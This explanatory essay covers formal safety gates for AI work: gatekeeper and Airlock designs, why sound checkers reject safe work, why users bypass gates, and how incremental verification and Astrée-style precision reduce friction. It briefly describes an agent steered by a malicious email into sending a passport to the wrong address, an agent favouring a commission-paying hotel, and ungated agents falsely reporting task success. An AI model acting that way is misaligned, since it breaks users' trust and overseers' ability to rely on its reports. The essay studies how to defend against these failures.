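# Making formal AI safety gates fast and accurate enough that people do not bypass them

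## What a formal gate is and why people go around it

A formal gate is a checkpoint that lets a piece of work, such as a software update, a payment or a control signal for a power grid, into use only if a program called the checker establishes that it meets a written rule. The AI system or person that produced the work is called the generator, and the rule, written in a form a machine can check, is called the specification. A formal gate offers stronger assurance than testing because the checker must establish that the rule holds in every case the specification covers, while tests show only how a program behaves on the inputs somebody thought to try.

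Formal gates reject some safe work, and their checks take time. Both problems give people a reason to bypass the gate, which then has no effect on their work. Much of the debate about formal gates for AI is therefore about how to reduce false rejections and delays without weakening the rule the gate enforces, and whether the reductions would last.

### The gatekeeper proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general design for AI systems. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The world model is necessary because a verifier cannot apply a rule such as "never injure a person" without a description of which actions lead to injury. Part of the paper's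 case for this design is that testing misses too much. The paper notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a research programme at the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), named this design a "gatekeeper" and described a workflow for it. AI models help human experts write the world model and the specification, and people audit both. An AI model then searches for a proof that the system stays within the specification and records it as a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a small checker can verify quickly. The checker is itself formally verified, and the system is deployed only if the certificate passes its check. The search for a proof may be long and hard, but an untrusted model can do it because a faulty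 proof fails the check. People need to trust only the checker, the world model and the specification, which together form the trusted base.

Dalrymple treated adoption as part of the problem from the start. He argued that a system's safety matters only if the system is "an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives". One of the programme's three technical areas existed to answer the objection that the economy would adopt mainstream AI and leave verified systems unused. The thesis also made a rough estimate, using a simple game-theoretic model, that rival developers could rationally agree to use powerful AI only behind such safeguards if the route to safety took less than 15 years and yielded more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way.

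The programme has since changed course, for two reasons given in Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 (May 2026). First, frontier AI advanced faster than the programme had expected, so ARIA moved £18 million, originally for fine-tuning specialised models, into tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that the competition to develop them separately would more likely than not have ended without a winner. Second, timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. If no agreement obliges developers to use gatekeepers, they will use them only if they find them worth using.

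*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) presents a design for a formal gate that governs an AI agent's individual actions. The agent runs inside an execution system called the Airlock. Two parties sign a formal contract, and the agent can access whatever the contract protects only through tools that the Airlock controls. Each tool request must include a proof that the contract will hold throughout the operation. The Airlock determines what must be proved, checks the agent's proof, and runs the request only if the proof is correct.

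In the Airlock's running example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip. The agent may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no qualifying rating, so no valid proof exists and the booking does not happen. Later, a malicious email leads the agent to try to send the passport to a different address, and that request also fails. The Airlock does not have to detect the commission or the malicious email to stop these actions.

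Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds whatever the agent does, under stated assumptions about the tools and the Airlock. They do not measure how much this way of working hinders the agent. If a proof exists but takes too long to find, the agent cannot carry out an acceptable request. The researchers ask that future evaluations report completed tasks alongside violations, so that a gate that rejects everything does not count as a success.

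### Why a sound checker refuses some safe work

A gate can wrongly accept an output that breaks the specification (a false acceptance) or wrongly refuse one that meets it (a false rejection). Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, define the rate of false acceptance as the share of defective outputs that a gate passes, and the rate of false rejection as the share of correct outputs that it refuses. They insist on publishing both, because a gate that refuses everything is worthless even though it never makes a false acceptance.

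A checker is sound if it never approves an output that breaks the specification, so its false-acceptance rate is zero. A check can look sound without being so. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 gates in their own catalogue that passed when the thing they were supposed to examine was missing, even though these gates had already shipped and passed review. A sound checker can also approve a bad output if the specification is incomplete. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates to match. The gate would approve an unusable trip because the trip satisfies the contract.

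Soundness has a price, which a short program can illustrate. Suppose the specification forbids deleting a user's files:

```
n = any whole number the user types in
r = the remainder when n × (n + 1) is divided by 2
if r equals 1, delete the user's files
```

One of any two neighbouring whole numbers is even, so their product is even. This means r is always 0, the deletion never happens, and the program is safe.

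Now suppose that, to save time, the checker tracks only the range in which each value lies. It records only that n is a whole number and that r is between 0 and 1. Because that range includes 1, the checker raises an alarm, a report that it could not prove some point in the program safe, and the gate refuses the program. If the programmer changes n + 1 to n + 2, the program really does delete files for some values of n, such as when n is 1 and the product is 3. The range for r is the same in both versions, so a sound checker that works only with ranges has to refuse both.

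A more precise checker could consider even and odd values of n separately and approve the first version, but it would need more computation. This may increase latency, the time between submitting an output and receiving the verdict. Greater precision reduces false rejections but cannot eliminate them, because no checkable rulebook admits every safe program and rejects every unsafe one, as Pérez-Acle (2026) proved in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. Latency, false rejections and the work of getting past a rejection together make up a gate's friction, the total burden it places on its users.

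### The claim that false rejections cost only efficiency

Designers of strict checkers have usually preferred rejecting correct work to accepting incorrect work. The Rust Book, an introduction to the programming language Rust, gives the standard defence. If the compiler accepted an incorrect program, users could no longer trust the language's guarantees, whereas rejecting a correct one inconveniences the programmer but "nothing catastrophic can occur".

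Recent frameworks for AI turn this attitude into a formal claim. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, describes a gate for engineering work that treats the AI system as an untrusted generator and admits only designs that pass a deterministic verifier. If the verifier is sound, every admitted design satisfies the approved specification, however unreliable the generator is. The verifier may refuse some correct designs, but this comes "at a cost in efficiency, not assurance". In Tan's trial, the AI-written design program for part of an aircraft wing passed all 23 checks at the first attempt, so the trial gives little evidence of how much efficiency is lost.

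*Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) proves a similar result for AI agents that work without supervision. The agent may report a task as done only after a check attached to each step has run and passed. If the checks are sound, cannot be bypassed, and together cover the goal, then the agent never reports a false success, and a check that wrongly fails can only stall the run.

In Deng's experiments, which ran three models on 70 tasks with five repetitions of each, the gated agent falsely reported success in 0.95% of runs, compared with 8.10% and 25.05% for two other systems. An earlier pilot used four easy tasks. The gated agent wrote correct code for all four but had confirmed only two when its 15 minutes ran out, while an ungated agent using the same model finished all four correctly. For a user with similar tasks, the gate would have been a burden with no benefit.

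The efficiency claim depends on soundness, as Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, makes clear. Han studies a series of fallible checks in which an answer gets through only if every check accepts it. At first sight a wrongly rejected answer costs only throughput, since the system can generate another. But some correct answers are much likelier than others to fail a check, and some errors fool it almost every time. After k checks the odds that a surviving answer is correct are

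odds after k checks = original odds × (average of βᵏ ÷ average of αᵏ),

where β is the chance that a given correct answer passes one check and α is the chance that a given wrong answer does. If errors that nearly always pass are more common than correct answers that nearly always pass, further checks eventually remove the correct answers faster, and what survives gets worse. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that a second gate can never raise the false-acceptance rate, and the two results are compatible. Fewer of the wrong answers get through, but they make up a growing part of everything that does. With a sound checker α is zero and the difficulty disappears.

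The claim's weaker premise is that nobody can avoid the gate, and soundness does not make that premise true. Deng lists it among the assumptions and enforces it in the agent's code, while Ciliberto and colleagues enforce it by isolating the agent inside the Airlock. Both measures constrain the AI agent, but not the developer who copies the code straight into production or the family that tires of failed bookings and hires an agent with no Airlock around it. A bypass here means putting an output into use without the check meant to apply to it. Where people can do that, a false rejection does reduce assurance somewhat, because it gives them a motive to bypass the gate.

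### When complying costs more than bypassing

Research on workplace security supplies a way to think about the motive. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. Much depended on the costs and benefits that compliance had, or that employees expected it to have, for themselves. Beautement and colleagues concluded that organisations should manage compliance like a financial budget, and that it can cap the effectiveness of any security measure. Their sample was small and the policies were not formal gates, but the same weighing of costs applies naturally to a developer waiting for a proof. Such a user has reason to comply when

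latency + (chance of rejection × cost of a rejection) < effort of bypassing + (chance of detection × sanction) + expected harm of bypassing,

with everything in one unit, such as minutes of the user's time.

A developer might wait 10 minutes for a verdict, face a 20% chance of rejection, and need two hours to get past a rejection. Complying would then take 10 + 24 = 34 minutes on average. Bypassing the gate might take 5 minutes, carry a 1% chance of a sanction that the developer considers as bad as 20 hours' work, and cause expected harm equivalent to another 10 minutes. That is equivalent to 5 + 12 + 10 = 27 minutes in total, so the developer goes around the gate. Either halving the chance of rejection or cutting the wait to 2 minutes would reverse the choice, by reducing the average time to comply to 22 or 26 minutes respectively. Doubling the chance of detection, and so of a sanction,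 would also reverse it, by raising the total for a bypass to 39 minutes. A saving too small to bring compliance below 27 minutes would not change this developer's choice, though it might change the choice of a colleague facing different delays and risks.

Whether users bypass a gate depends on the probabilities, gains and losses they perceive. People under pressure often use rules of thumb to reach a satisfactory choice, as Bentham's Gaze's *By revisiting security training through economics principles* (2020) explains, and they judge these quantities quickly. A few memorable false rejections may therefore influence them more than the gate's average record. Their judgment of losses is especially suspect, since much of the harm from an unsafe change may fall on people other than the one who decides to bypass the gate.

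The consequences for safety can be large. Suppose developers produce 10,000 changes, 200 of them unsafe, and we compare three gates with invented error and bypass rates. A "perfect" gate here makes no false acceptances.

| Gate | Bypass rate | Unsafe changes that bypass it | Unsafe changes it wrongly admits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, high friction | 25% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Looser, misses 10% of unsafe changes | 2% | 4 | about 20 | about 24 |
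| Perfect, low friction | 2% | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The looser gate lets fewer than half as many unsafe changes into use as the strict gate that people bypass. If the bypass rate is b and the false-acceptance rate is a, the share of unsafe changes that gets into use is b + (1 − b) × a. This share is 11.8% for the looser gate, so a perfect gate is safer as long as people bypass it less than 11.8% of the time. A perfect gate with little friction would be better than both, provided that someone can build one and that reducing friction does lower the bypass rate.

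The arithmetic assumes that developers are equally likely to bypass the gate for safe and unsafe changes. If they take more care over changes they recognise as risky, fewer unsafe changes will get through than calculated. But if they bypass the gate mainly after it has refused their work, more will get through, because a sound gate refuses every unsafe change and only some of the safe ones. Suppose it refuses all 200 unsafe changes and 800 safe ones, and developers push half of the refused changes through without looking into the reasons. They then bypass the gate for 500 changes, only 5% of the total, but 100 of those are unsafe. If the same 500 bypasses were spread randomly across all the changes, about 10 would be unsafe.

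### Four views on what to do

Builders of verification tools tend to want to keep the specification as it is and make the checker faster and more precise. The checker would also return a reason with each refusal so that the generator can repair its output. Ammann leans this way in the revised thesis, calling for parallel checking fast enough for an AI agent to propose, check and revise at its own pace, and for a system in which a new fact does not force a recheck of everything already established.

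Safety engineers and risk managers more often want to apply strict checks selectively. Tan, for instance, decides for each unit of an engineering workflow whether a deterministic check, a statistical check or human judgement should govern admission, and whether AI should take part at all. A strict checker can also allow recorded exceptions, which are marked places where it accepts a claim without proof and logs that it did so. Being selective reduces friction where errors matter least, but it is dangerous if people misjudge where that is.

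A third approach, familiar to engineers who design control systems, changes what happens when a check fails. A power grid cannot stop while somebody repairs a proof, so Dalrymple's 2024 thesis included a backup policy, less capable but easier to guarantee, that would take over whenever verification of the main policy failed. This lets work continue after a refusal. Deferred verification goes further by letting reversible actions take effect before they are checked, with a way to undo them.

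The remaining view is that people will loosen gates however little friction the gates cause, changing a gate or its specification so that it refuses less than intended. This view comes more naturally to people who study how organisations treat safety rules under commercial pressure. The inequality above describes a user facing a fixed gate, but the organisation that owns the gate can change it, and may gain a competitive advantage by doing so even when each check adds little friction. Bypass rates would not reveal the change, since every output would still go through the gate.

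## Making the gate faster by rechecking only what changed

Many builders of verification tools think latency is the main obstacle to people using them. Developers wait for a verdict on every submission, including those the gate accepts. Leino and Wüstholz (2015) warned in *Fine-Grained Caching of Verification Results* that slow verifiers can frustrate users into giving up on formal verification altogether.

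On this view, most of the waiting is unnecessary because a typical edit touches a small part of a program, and a checker that starts from scratch spends most of its time proving things it has already proved. The checker can instead prove each part separately, store the results, and recheck only the parts that an edit could affect. The gate then enforces the same rule in less time.

### Proving each part separately

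This method, called compositional verification, divides a program into procedures, which are named pieces of code that can call one another. Each procedure has a summary of what it requires from its callers and what it guarantees in return.

Suppose an online shop has a procedure called `discount`. Its summary guarantees that the discount is never below zero or above the price. Another procedure, `charge`, subtracts the discount from the price, and the specification forbids negative bills. To prove that `charge` is safe, the checker needs the code of `charge` and the summary of `discount`, but not the code of `discount`. It proves separately that `discount` satisfies its summary.

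If a developer rewrites `discount` to run faster and it still fulfils the same summary, the proof for `charge` remains valid, so the checker only needs to check the new `discount`. If the developer instead adds a €5 loyalty bonus, the discount can exceed the price by up to €5. The summary then has to change, and the checker must recheck every procedure that calls `discount`. It stops at any caller whose own summary is unchanged and otherwise continues to that procedure's callers. Here the check of `charge` fails, because a loyal customer who buys something for €3 could receive a bill for −€2.

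Rechecking only the affected procedures can cut a wait from minutes to seconds. Suppose a program has 1,000 procedures and each takes 2 seconds to check. A full check takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. If an edit to one procedure leaves its summary unchanged, the checker rechecks only that procedure, which takes 2 seconds. If the edit changes the summary and three procedures depend on it, the checker rechecks all four in 8 seconds, provided that the three callers' summaries stay the same. An AI agent that makes 50 edits of the first kind would wait 100 seconds, compared with almost 28 hours if every edit required a full check.

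Leino and Wüstholz built this kind of reuse into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny programmers write the summaries themselves, so a summary changes only when somebody edits it. If an edit only adds a guarantee, the verifier does not recheck the callers' old proofs, because everything they relied on is still true. To reuse results within a procedure, the system also computes a checksum, a short fingerprint of text, for each statement and those before it. If the checksum of a previously proved statement has not changed, the verifier assumes the result and checks the rest. In some cases the wait fell from tens of seconds to about one second.

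### What a stored proof must match

Reuse is sound only if the checker can tell when a stored proof no longer applies. It therefore files each result under a key, usually a checksum of everything the proof depends on, and reuses the result only if the key still matches. The key must cover at least four things:

- **The procedure's code.** Without it, a developer could replace a proved procedure with an unsafe one and keep the old verdict.
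- **The summaries of the procedures it calls.** If the key for `charge` covered only its own code, the gate would reuse the old proof after the loyalty bonus and admit a program that produces negative bills.
- **The specification.** If the shop introduces a minimum charge of €1, a proof that bills are never negative does not establish that the program meets the new rule.
- **The checker's version and settings.** If an update fixes a bug that made the checker accept false proofs, verdicts from the old version may be wrong.

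A stale key can therefore make a sound checker accept programs it should reject. The Dafny bug report *Enable safely using doo files that were verified against other doo files* describes such a case. A developer verifies project B against library A, then builds project C using B and a different library, A*. The two libraries have the same type signature, meaning their procedures take and return the same kinds of data, but they may behave differently. Dafny can report that everything verifies even though nobody has checked B against A*. The proposed remedy involves a checksum for the library.

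*Learning to Formulate* (Ding and Shang, 2026) proves a theorem about when proofs can be safely reused. It represents definitions, assumptions and proofs as a graph in which each item points to the items it depends on. Every proof the system keeps remains valid if the graph records every dependency and contains no cycles, and if the checker re-examines everything a change affects and accepts a proof only after accepting the proofs it depends on. The Dafny case violates the requirement to record every dependency. That requirement is probably the hardest to meet in practice, because programs depend on libraries, compilers and settings that are easy to overlook.

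A designer could avoid omissions by including the whole program in every cache key, but then any edit would invalidate every proof. Designers of practical tools try to include only what affects the result. Dafny's checksums ignore comments and spacing, and the cache in OCaml's *why3find* package combines a checksum of the statement to be proved with an identifier for the prover. The cache also becomes part of the gate's trusted base, since anyone who can write a false entry into it can get unsafe work admitted. Storing a certificate with each result would reduce this risk, because a small checker could recheck the certificate before the result is reused.

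### Fast reports at Facebook

Some of the best-known evidence that speed affects developers' behaviour comes from Infer, a tool that Facebook uses to find bugs in its software. Infer generates a summary of each procedure from the code, so programmers don't have to write one. These summaries let it follow an error through several procedures and still analyse a code change without processing the whole program.

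Facebook first ran Infer every night on its entire Android codebase. The Infer team reviewed the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them, but the developers fixed almost none. The team then ran the same analysis on each code change during code review, when colleagues were already discussing the change. The fix rate rose to over 70%, although the share of false reports stayed the same. Analyzing a change took about 15 minutes on average, while analyzing a whole app could take more than an hour.

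A faster nightly run would have provided only some of the benefits of reporting problems during code review. Facebook's developers explained that a report during review arrived while they still had the code in mind, so they did not have to put aside another task. It also went to the person whose change had introduced the problem, while the nightly reports sometimes went to people who had never worked on the code.

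Infer also differs from a formal gate in that it comments on changes without blocking them, and it can miss bugs. For example, its developers gave up on proving that programs were entirely free of data races, in which two parts of a program access the same memory at once and at least one changes it, so that they could deliver a useful tool sooner. Programmers can ignore Infer's comments, so the 70% fix rate shows that people will act on timely reports, but not whether they would tolerate a gate that blocks their changes.

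The bypass example in the previous section shows why this difference matters. On average, that developer loses 24 minutes to rejections alone and would lose 27 by bypassing the gate, so even with an instant verdict, complying would save only 3 minutes. If the chance of rejection rose from 20% to 25%, the developer would bypass the gate even with no wait.

### How much checking time reuse saves

*Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (Bianculli, Filieri and colleagues, 2026) measures how much time incremental checking saves on programs written in a subset of C. Matching logic is a formal system for describing a program's possible states. The researchers checked each program, changed it, and then compared how long an incremental check and a new full check took.

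In one group of programs, each had 54 lines and seven independent functions, and each altered version changed one function. Bianculli and colleagues report an average speed-up of about 15 times for this group, although the average times in their results, 1.127 and 0.049 seconds, imply 23 times. Individual speed-ups varied widely, and they were smaller in several other groups.

| Program and change | Full check | Incremental check | Speed-up |
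|---|---|---|---|
| Seven independent functions, change to a simple one | 1.27 s | 0.009 s | 141 |
| Same program, change to the function that takes longest to check | 0.32 s | 0.22 s | 1.4 |
| Same functions plus one that calls them all, average | 1.19 s | 0.22 s | about 5 |
| Avionics program without summaries, average | 14.1 s | 11.1 s | 1.3 |
| Search-tree program without summaries, change to code used throughout | 2,416 s | 1,612 s | 1.5 |
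| Search-tree program without summaries, change to one rarely used function | 2,249 s | 90 s | 25 |

A single function accounted for most of the checking time in the seven-function programs. The checker could skip that function when the change was elsewhere, but it saved little time when the function itself changed, partly because those changes often introduced an easily found error that shortened the full check. The result for the avionics program shows how much the method depends on summaries. Without them, the checker had to follow the program's execution from one procedure to the next, and an early change could affect everything after it. The larger gains therefore require good summaries, which somebody has to write or a tool has to infer. The longest program in these experiments had 450 lines, so the results are weak evidence of the speed-up in a large codebase.

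Ding and Shang's experiments involved AI agents directly. In their proposed system, an agent designs chips and software for running AI models in steps, each adding detail to the previous design. At every step, the checker proves that the more detailed version still does what the earlier one did.

The researchers first tested reuse on a five-step matrix multiplication design they had written by hand. By the fifth step, a full check required 92 queries to the solver, the program that searches for proofs. Reusing earlier proofs reduced this to 27 and made checking 2.51 times faster. The design favoured reuse because each new step left the premises of the earlier proofs unchanged. At the first step there was nothing to reuse, so the extra bookkeeping made checking slightly slower.

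Less of the earlier checking could be reused when an agent edited an existing program. Across seven edits, total checking time fell from 10.74 to 8.56 seconds, a speed-up of 1.25 times. Reusing whole proofs whose premises had not changed saved less than 2%, because the edits invalidated a large part of the proof structure. Most of the saving came from reusing the results of individual solver queries within that part that were still identical. Over a longer history of 59 versions, the speed-up was only 1.15 times. Ding and Shang also used this history to develop their method, so the method may perform worse on new edits.

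### Edits that affect much of the program

Seven edits to one program are too few to show how AI agents generally affect reuse, but agents could plausibly make it harder. Human programmers tend to keep changes small because rewriting code takes effort, while an agent can restructure half a program in one submission. If an agent rewrites 500 of the 1,000 procedures in the earlier example, the check takes at least 1,000 seconds, even if every summary stays the same.

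Edits to shared definitions cause a similar problem. Suppose 900 procedures rely on the definition of a valid customer account, and rechecking them after any change to it takes 1,800 seconds. If only one edit in 100 changes this definition and the rest take 2 seconds each to check, the average check takes about 20 seconds, which is 100 times faster than a full check. But the developer who makes that one edit waits half an hour, and the edit accounts for about 90% of all checking time.

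Running checks in parallel can shorten these waits. Once the summaries are fixed, the checker can examine each procedure independently, so 100 machines could in principle check all 1,000 procedures in 20 seconds. This requires more computing power, and submissions may have to wait for a free machine as more of them arrive. Developers could also instruct an agent to preserve existing summaries wherever possible, which would keep its changes from spreading to callers.

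Choosing a summary also means trading speed against precision. A summary of `discount` that guarantees only a value between zero and the price will stay valid through many edits. But if a caller needs the discount to be exactly 10%, the gate cannot use that summary to prove the caller safe, so it may reject a correct program. A more detailed summary would avoid the false rejection, but it would change more often and force more rechecks.

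### When a solver fails on an unchanged program

Reuse also becomes less effective when the solver is unstable. Dafny and similar tools rely on SMT solvers, which determine whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. To prove that a bill is never negative, for example, the verifier uses the solver to show that no permitted input could make it negative. The search can be enormous, so solvers use rules of thumb to choose what to try first. A change that makes no logical difference, such as renaming a variable, can alter that order and make a previously quick proof run out of time.

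Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, tested this on 60,000 versions of solver queries, made by reordering the conditions in each query without changing their meaning. They counted a query as unstable if the solver's running times varied by at least as much as their average, or if it finished some versions but ran out of time on others. The unstable share ranged from 0% to 29%, depending on the solver and the type of query, and harder queries tended to be less stable. The queries came mainly from other kinds of verification tools, so the rates may differ for Dafny.

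A cache protects users from instability only while its keys match. When a shared definition or the solver changes, the checker has to redo old proof searches. This adds delay, and instability can make some searches fail, causing the gate to reject a program that still meets its specification. According to *Accelerating Automated Program Verifiers by Automatic Proof Localization* (2025), caching helps only when the statement to be proved is entirely unchanged, and even a small, irrelevant change requires a new proof.

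*Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tested several solvers on 4,086 queries from projects that developers had verified with the solver Z3 in Verus, a tool for Rust programs. The results suggest how many proofs a change of solver might break. With a limit of 10 seconds per query, cvc5 proved 90.5% of the queries and Alt-Ergo 77.4%. Z3 itself proved only 82.7% when it also had to record its proofs, though this rose to 97.7% with a 60-second limit. The comparison favours Z3, because the developers had presumably adjusted their programs until Z3 accepted them, but a team that changes its solver would also have programs adjusted to suit the old one.

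Amazon Web Services (AWS) encountered these problems when it rebuilt the engine that authorises requests to its services. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* (Chakarov et al., 2025) reports that the engineers wrote the new engine in Dafny and proved that it met its specification. As the project grew, most changes to the code or its environment broke at least one proof, and the repairs delayed deployment by up to 14 days. Running checks in parallel cut verification time from 30 minutes to less than 10, which was useful but small compared with the delays from repairing proofs.

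The engineers therefore also rewrote the most fragile proofs to hide definitions from the solver except where a proof needed them. This helps because irrelevant information is one cause of instability, as *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) notes. The number of fragile proof conditions fell from 41 to 4, but the proofs for one module grew from 300 lines to 1,100. To prevent longer delays later, the team also began blocking changes that would make proofs significantly less stable. This adds some friction because the gate now refuses some changes that meet the specification.

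Dividing proofs into smaller modules can also help. *Incremental Proof Development in Dafny with Module-Based Induction* (Ho and Pit-Claudel, 2024) reports that this made certain Dafny proofs much more stable. Another option is to rely less on automatic search. Researchers working on Cedar, a language for writing authorisation policies, moved its formal model from Dafny to Lean, where people write proofs in more detail. Small changes to the program and minor updates to Dafny or Z3 had been making proofs time out. More detailed proofs need less searching but take more work to write, so this method may depend on AI systems doing much of that work.

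## Making the gate more precise without letting unsafe work through

Caching and parallel checking give users a verdict sooner but do not change it. Reducing false rejections requires a more precise checker. However, a change meant to remove false alarms could also remove true ones, letting unsafe work through the gate.

### Where false alarms come from

Many sound checkers use abstract interpretation, which runs a program on descriptions of sets of values instead of on individual values. A description might be a range, as in the earlier file-deletion example. For each instruction, the checker calculates a new description that includes every value that could occur. The description may also include impossible values, so the checker over-approximates the program's behaviour. An alarm is false when only impossible values break the specification.

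Tracking each variable's range separately causes many false alarms because it does not record how two variables are related. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example from eBPF, a system that lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The program writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte u and can take up at most 800 − u bytes, so it ends no later than byte u + (800 − u) = 800, and the program is safe.

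Linux checks such programs with the eBPF verifier, which keeps a separate range for each value. It calculates that the second record starts between byte 0 and byte 800 and is between 0 and 800 bytes long. Adding the two ranges suggests that the record could end at byte 1,600, so the verifier rejects the program.

A checker can avoid this mistake by recording relations between variables. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2007) discusses two ways to do this. Octagons set limits on the sums and differences of pairs of variables, so one could record that the start plus the length is at most 800. The analysis time grows with the cube of the number of variables, so doubling the variables makes the analysis eight times slower. Polyhedra can express more complicated relations, but their analysis time grows exponentially. Tracking every relation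 in a large program is therefore impractical.

### Tailoring the checker to one kind of program

In work first presented in 2003, Blanchet and colleagues reduced this problem by building Astrée, a checker for a single family of C programs. These are control programs that read their inputs, compute, and write their outputs at every tick of a clock. Astrée checks them for run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or reading outside an array.

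The researchers began with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume any alarms the checker raised were false. They ran the checker, picked some alarms, and traced each one back to the point where the checker had lost precision. Sometimes a better calculation was enough to remove the alarm. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, subtracting the range of 0.2x from the range of x gives −0.2 to 1. Simplifying x − 0.2x to 0.8x first gives the correct range, 0 to 0.8.

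In other cases the checker could not represent a fact it needed, so the researchers added new kinds of description, called abstract domains. One domain relates counters to the clock. These programs count each event at most once per tick and the system runs for a limited time, which limits how high a counter can go, but a checker that tracks only ranges cannot rule out overflow. Another domain relates yes-or-no variables to numbers, which helps when a program stores the answer to "is x zero?" and later divides by x only if the answer was no.

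A third domain deals with digital filters, which smooth incoming signals and are common in control software. A typical filter updates two numbers at every tick:

new X = 1.5 × X − 0.7 × Y + t
new Y = old X

Suppose the input t is between −1 and 1, and X and Y both start between −10 and 10. The checker's range for X grows to between −23 and 23 after one tick, then to between −42.5 and 42.5, and it keeps growing until the checker reports a possible overflow. The actual values stay small because X and Y cannot keep taking the worst combination. Blanchet and colleagues proved that, for a large enough k, if X² − 1.5XY + 0.7Y² is at most k before a tick, it is still at most k afterwards. The values of X and Y that satisfy this condition form an ellipse. Here k = 37.5 is enough, so a filter that starts at zero keeps X between about −14 and 14. Astrée also adds a margin for rounding errors.

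On the researchers' main test program, which had 132,000 lines, the checker they started from raised 1,200 false alarms. These changes reduced that to 11, and to 3 on some versions of the program.

To save time, Astrée used octagons only for small groups of related variables. It formed 2,600 groups, averaging four variables each, but only 400 improved the result. The researchers could run a full analysis at night to find the useful groups and use only those the next day. This cut the time for the largest program from 100 minutes to 40. An outdated list of groups cannot make the checker unsound, because leaving out a group only reduces precision.

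According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, in November 2003 Astrée automatically proved the Airbus A340's main flight-control software free of run-time errors. Airbus also used it on the A380's flight-control software before the plane first flew in 2005.

*Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* describes how two Airbus engineers, Souyris and Delmas, dealt with the alarms on another control program of about 200,000 lines. The first run produced 467 alarms, and adjusting general settings reduced them to 327. Many of the remaining alarms came from one function, which divided by the difference between neighbouring entries in a table. In the case they examined, the entries always differed by more than 1, but Astrée considered all positions in the table together and could not rule out a difference of zero. The engineers added an instruction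 to analyse each position separately, and the total fell to 11. They eventually eliminated every false alarm.

The engineers' instruction did not weaken the check, because it made Astrée analyse part of the program more closely, and Astrée still checked whether the division was safe. The engineers also supplied facts about the program's environment, such as the longest time it can run. Astrée cannot check these facts, so they belong to the trusted base, and an error in them could cause Astrée to accept an unsafe program.

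Removing alarms by improving the analysis is also safer than asking people to dismiss them. Astrée assumes that a program stops when it reaches an error, so if x might be zero and the program divides by x twice, only the first division raises an alarm. An engineer who wrongly dismissed that alarm would get no warning about the second division. At least one of the 11 remaining alarms identified a genuine problem, a line of code whose meaning the C standard leaves to the compiler.

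Astrée's precision depends on how similar the programs it is designed for are to each other. Engineers generate most of the code automatically from diagrams, so the same patterns recur and one refinement can remove hundreds of alarms. Astrée does not handle programs that request memory while running or contain procedures that call themselves, which rules out much ordinary software. École Normale Supérieure estimates that general-purpose analysers typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. Even a 1% rate would mean 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations.

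An AI coding agent may write a web service and then a database tool, so a checker tailored to one family of programs would help little with much of its work. The gate's owner could require the agent to write in a restricted style, but the gate would then refuse safe programs written in any other style. Tailoring is more promising where an organisation produces many similar programs and a mistake would be serious enough to justify the specialists' time.

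### Asking for a proof only where the checker is stuck

The eBPF verifier checks programs for many purposes, including networking, monitoring and security, so its developers cannot tailor it to one narrow family of programs. Its false rejections can cause outages. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes one involving Cilium, a system that enforces network rules. After a machine restarted, the verifier rejected valid networking programs, and an entire cluster of machines lost its connections.

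The problem behind the outage involved code that could never run. Suppose the verifier has determined from a value's individual bits that the value is exactly 15, but its range for that value is 0 to 15. The program then tests whether the value is at most 10. An older version of the verifier checked only the range, so it analyzed the case where the test succeeds. It narrowed the range to 0 to 10, which contradicted the bits. When it detected the contradiction, it reset the range to all possible numbers and continued. It could then reject the program because of an error in code that could never run.

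Vishwanathan and colleagues designed a quick test for such contradictions, which lets the verifier skip the impossible branch. The test removes one source of false rejections and added 1.48% to the verifier's work on average, but the verifier still cannot prove that the second record in the 800-byte buffer fits. Adding octagons or a full solver to the kernel would make the kernel slower and much more complicated, and a bug in the kernel could compromise the whole machine.

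Sun (2025), in *bpf*, a set of proposed changes to Linux, suggests keeping the simple verifier and asking for a proof only when it gets stuck. Developers currently have to restructure rejected programs by trial and error, partly because the error messages are hard to relate to their code. Under Sun's design, the eBPF Certificate Framework, the following happens instead:

1. The verifier reaches an operation that it cannot prove safe and traces back to the instructions that affect it.
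2. It writes down exactly what those instructions compute, without using ranges.
3. From this it forms a condition stating that the program reaches the operation and the safety check fails. If the condition can never hold, the operation is safe.
4. The kernel sends the condition to an ordinary program outside the kernel, where the solver cvc5 searches for a proof that the condition is impossible.
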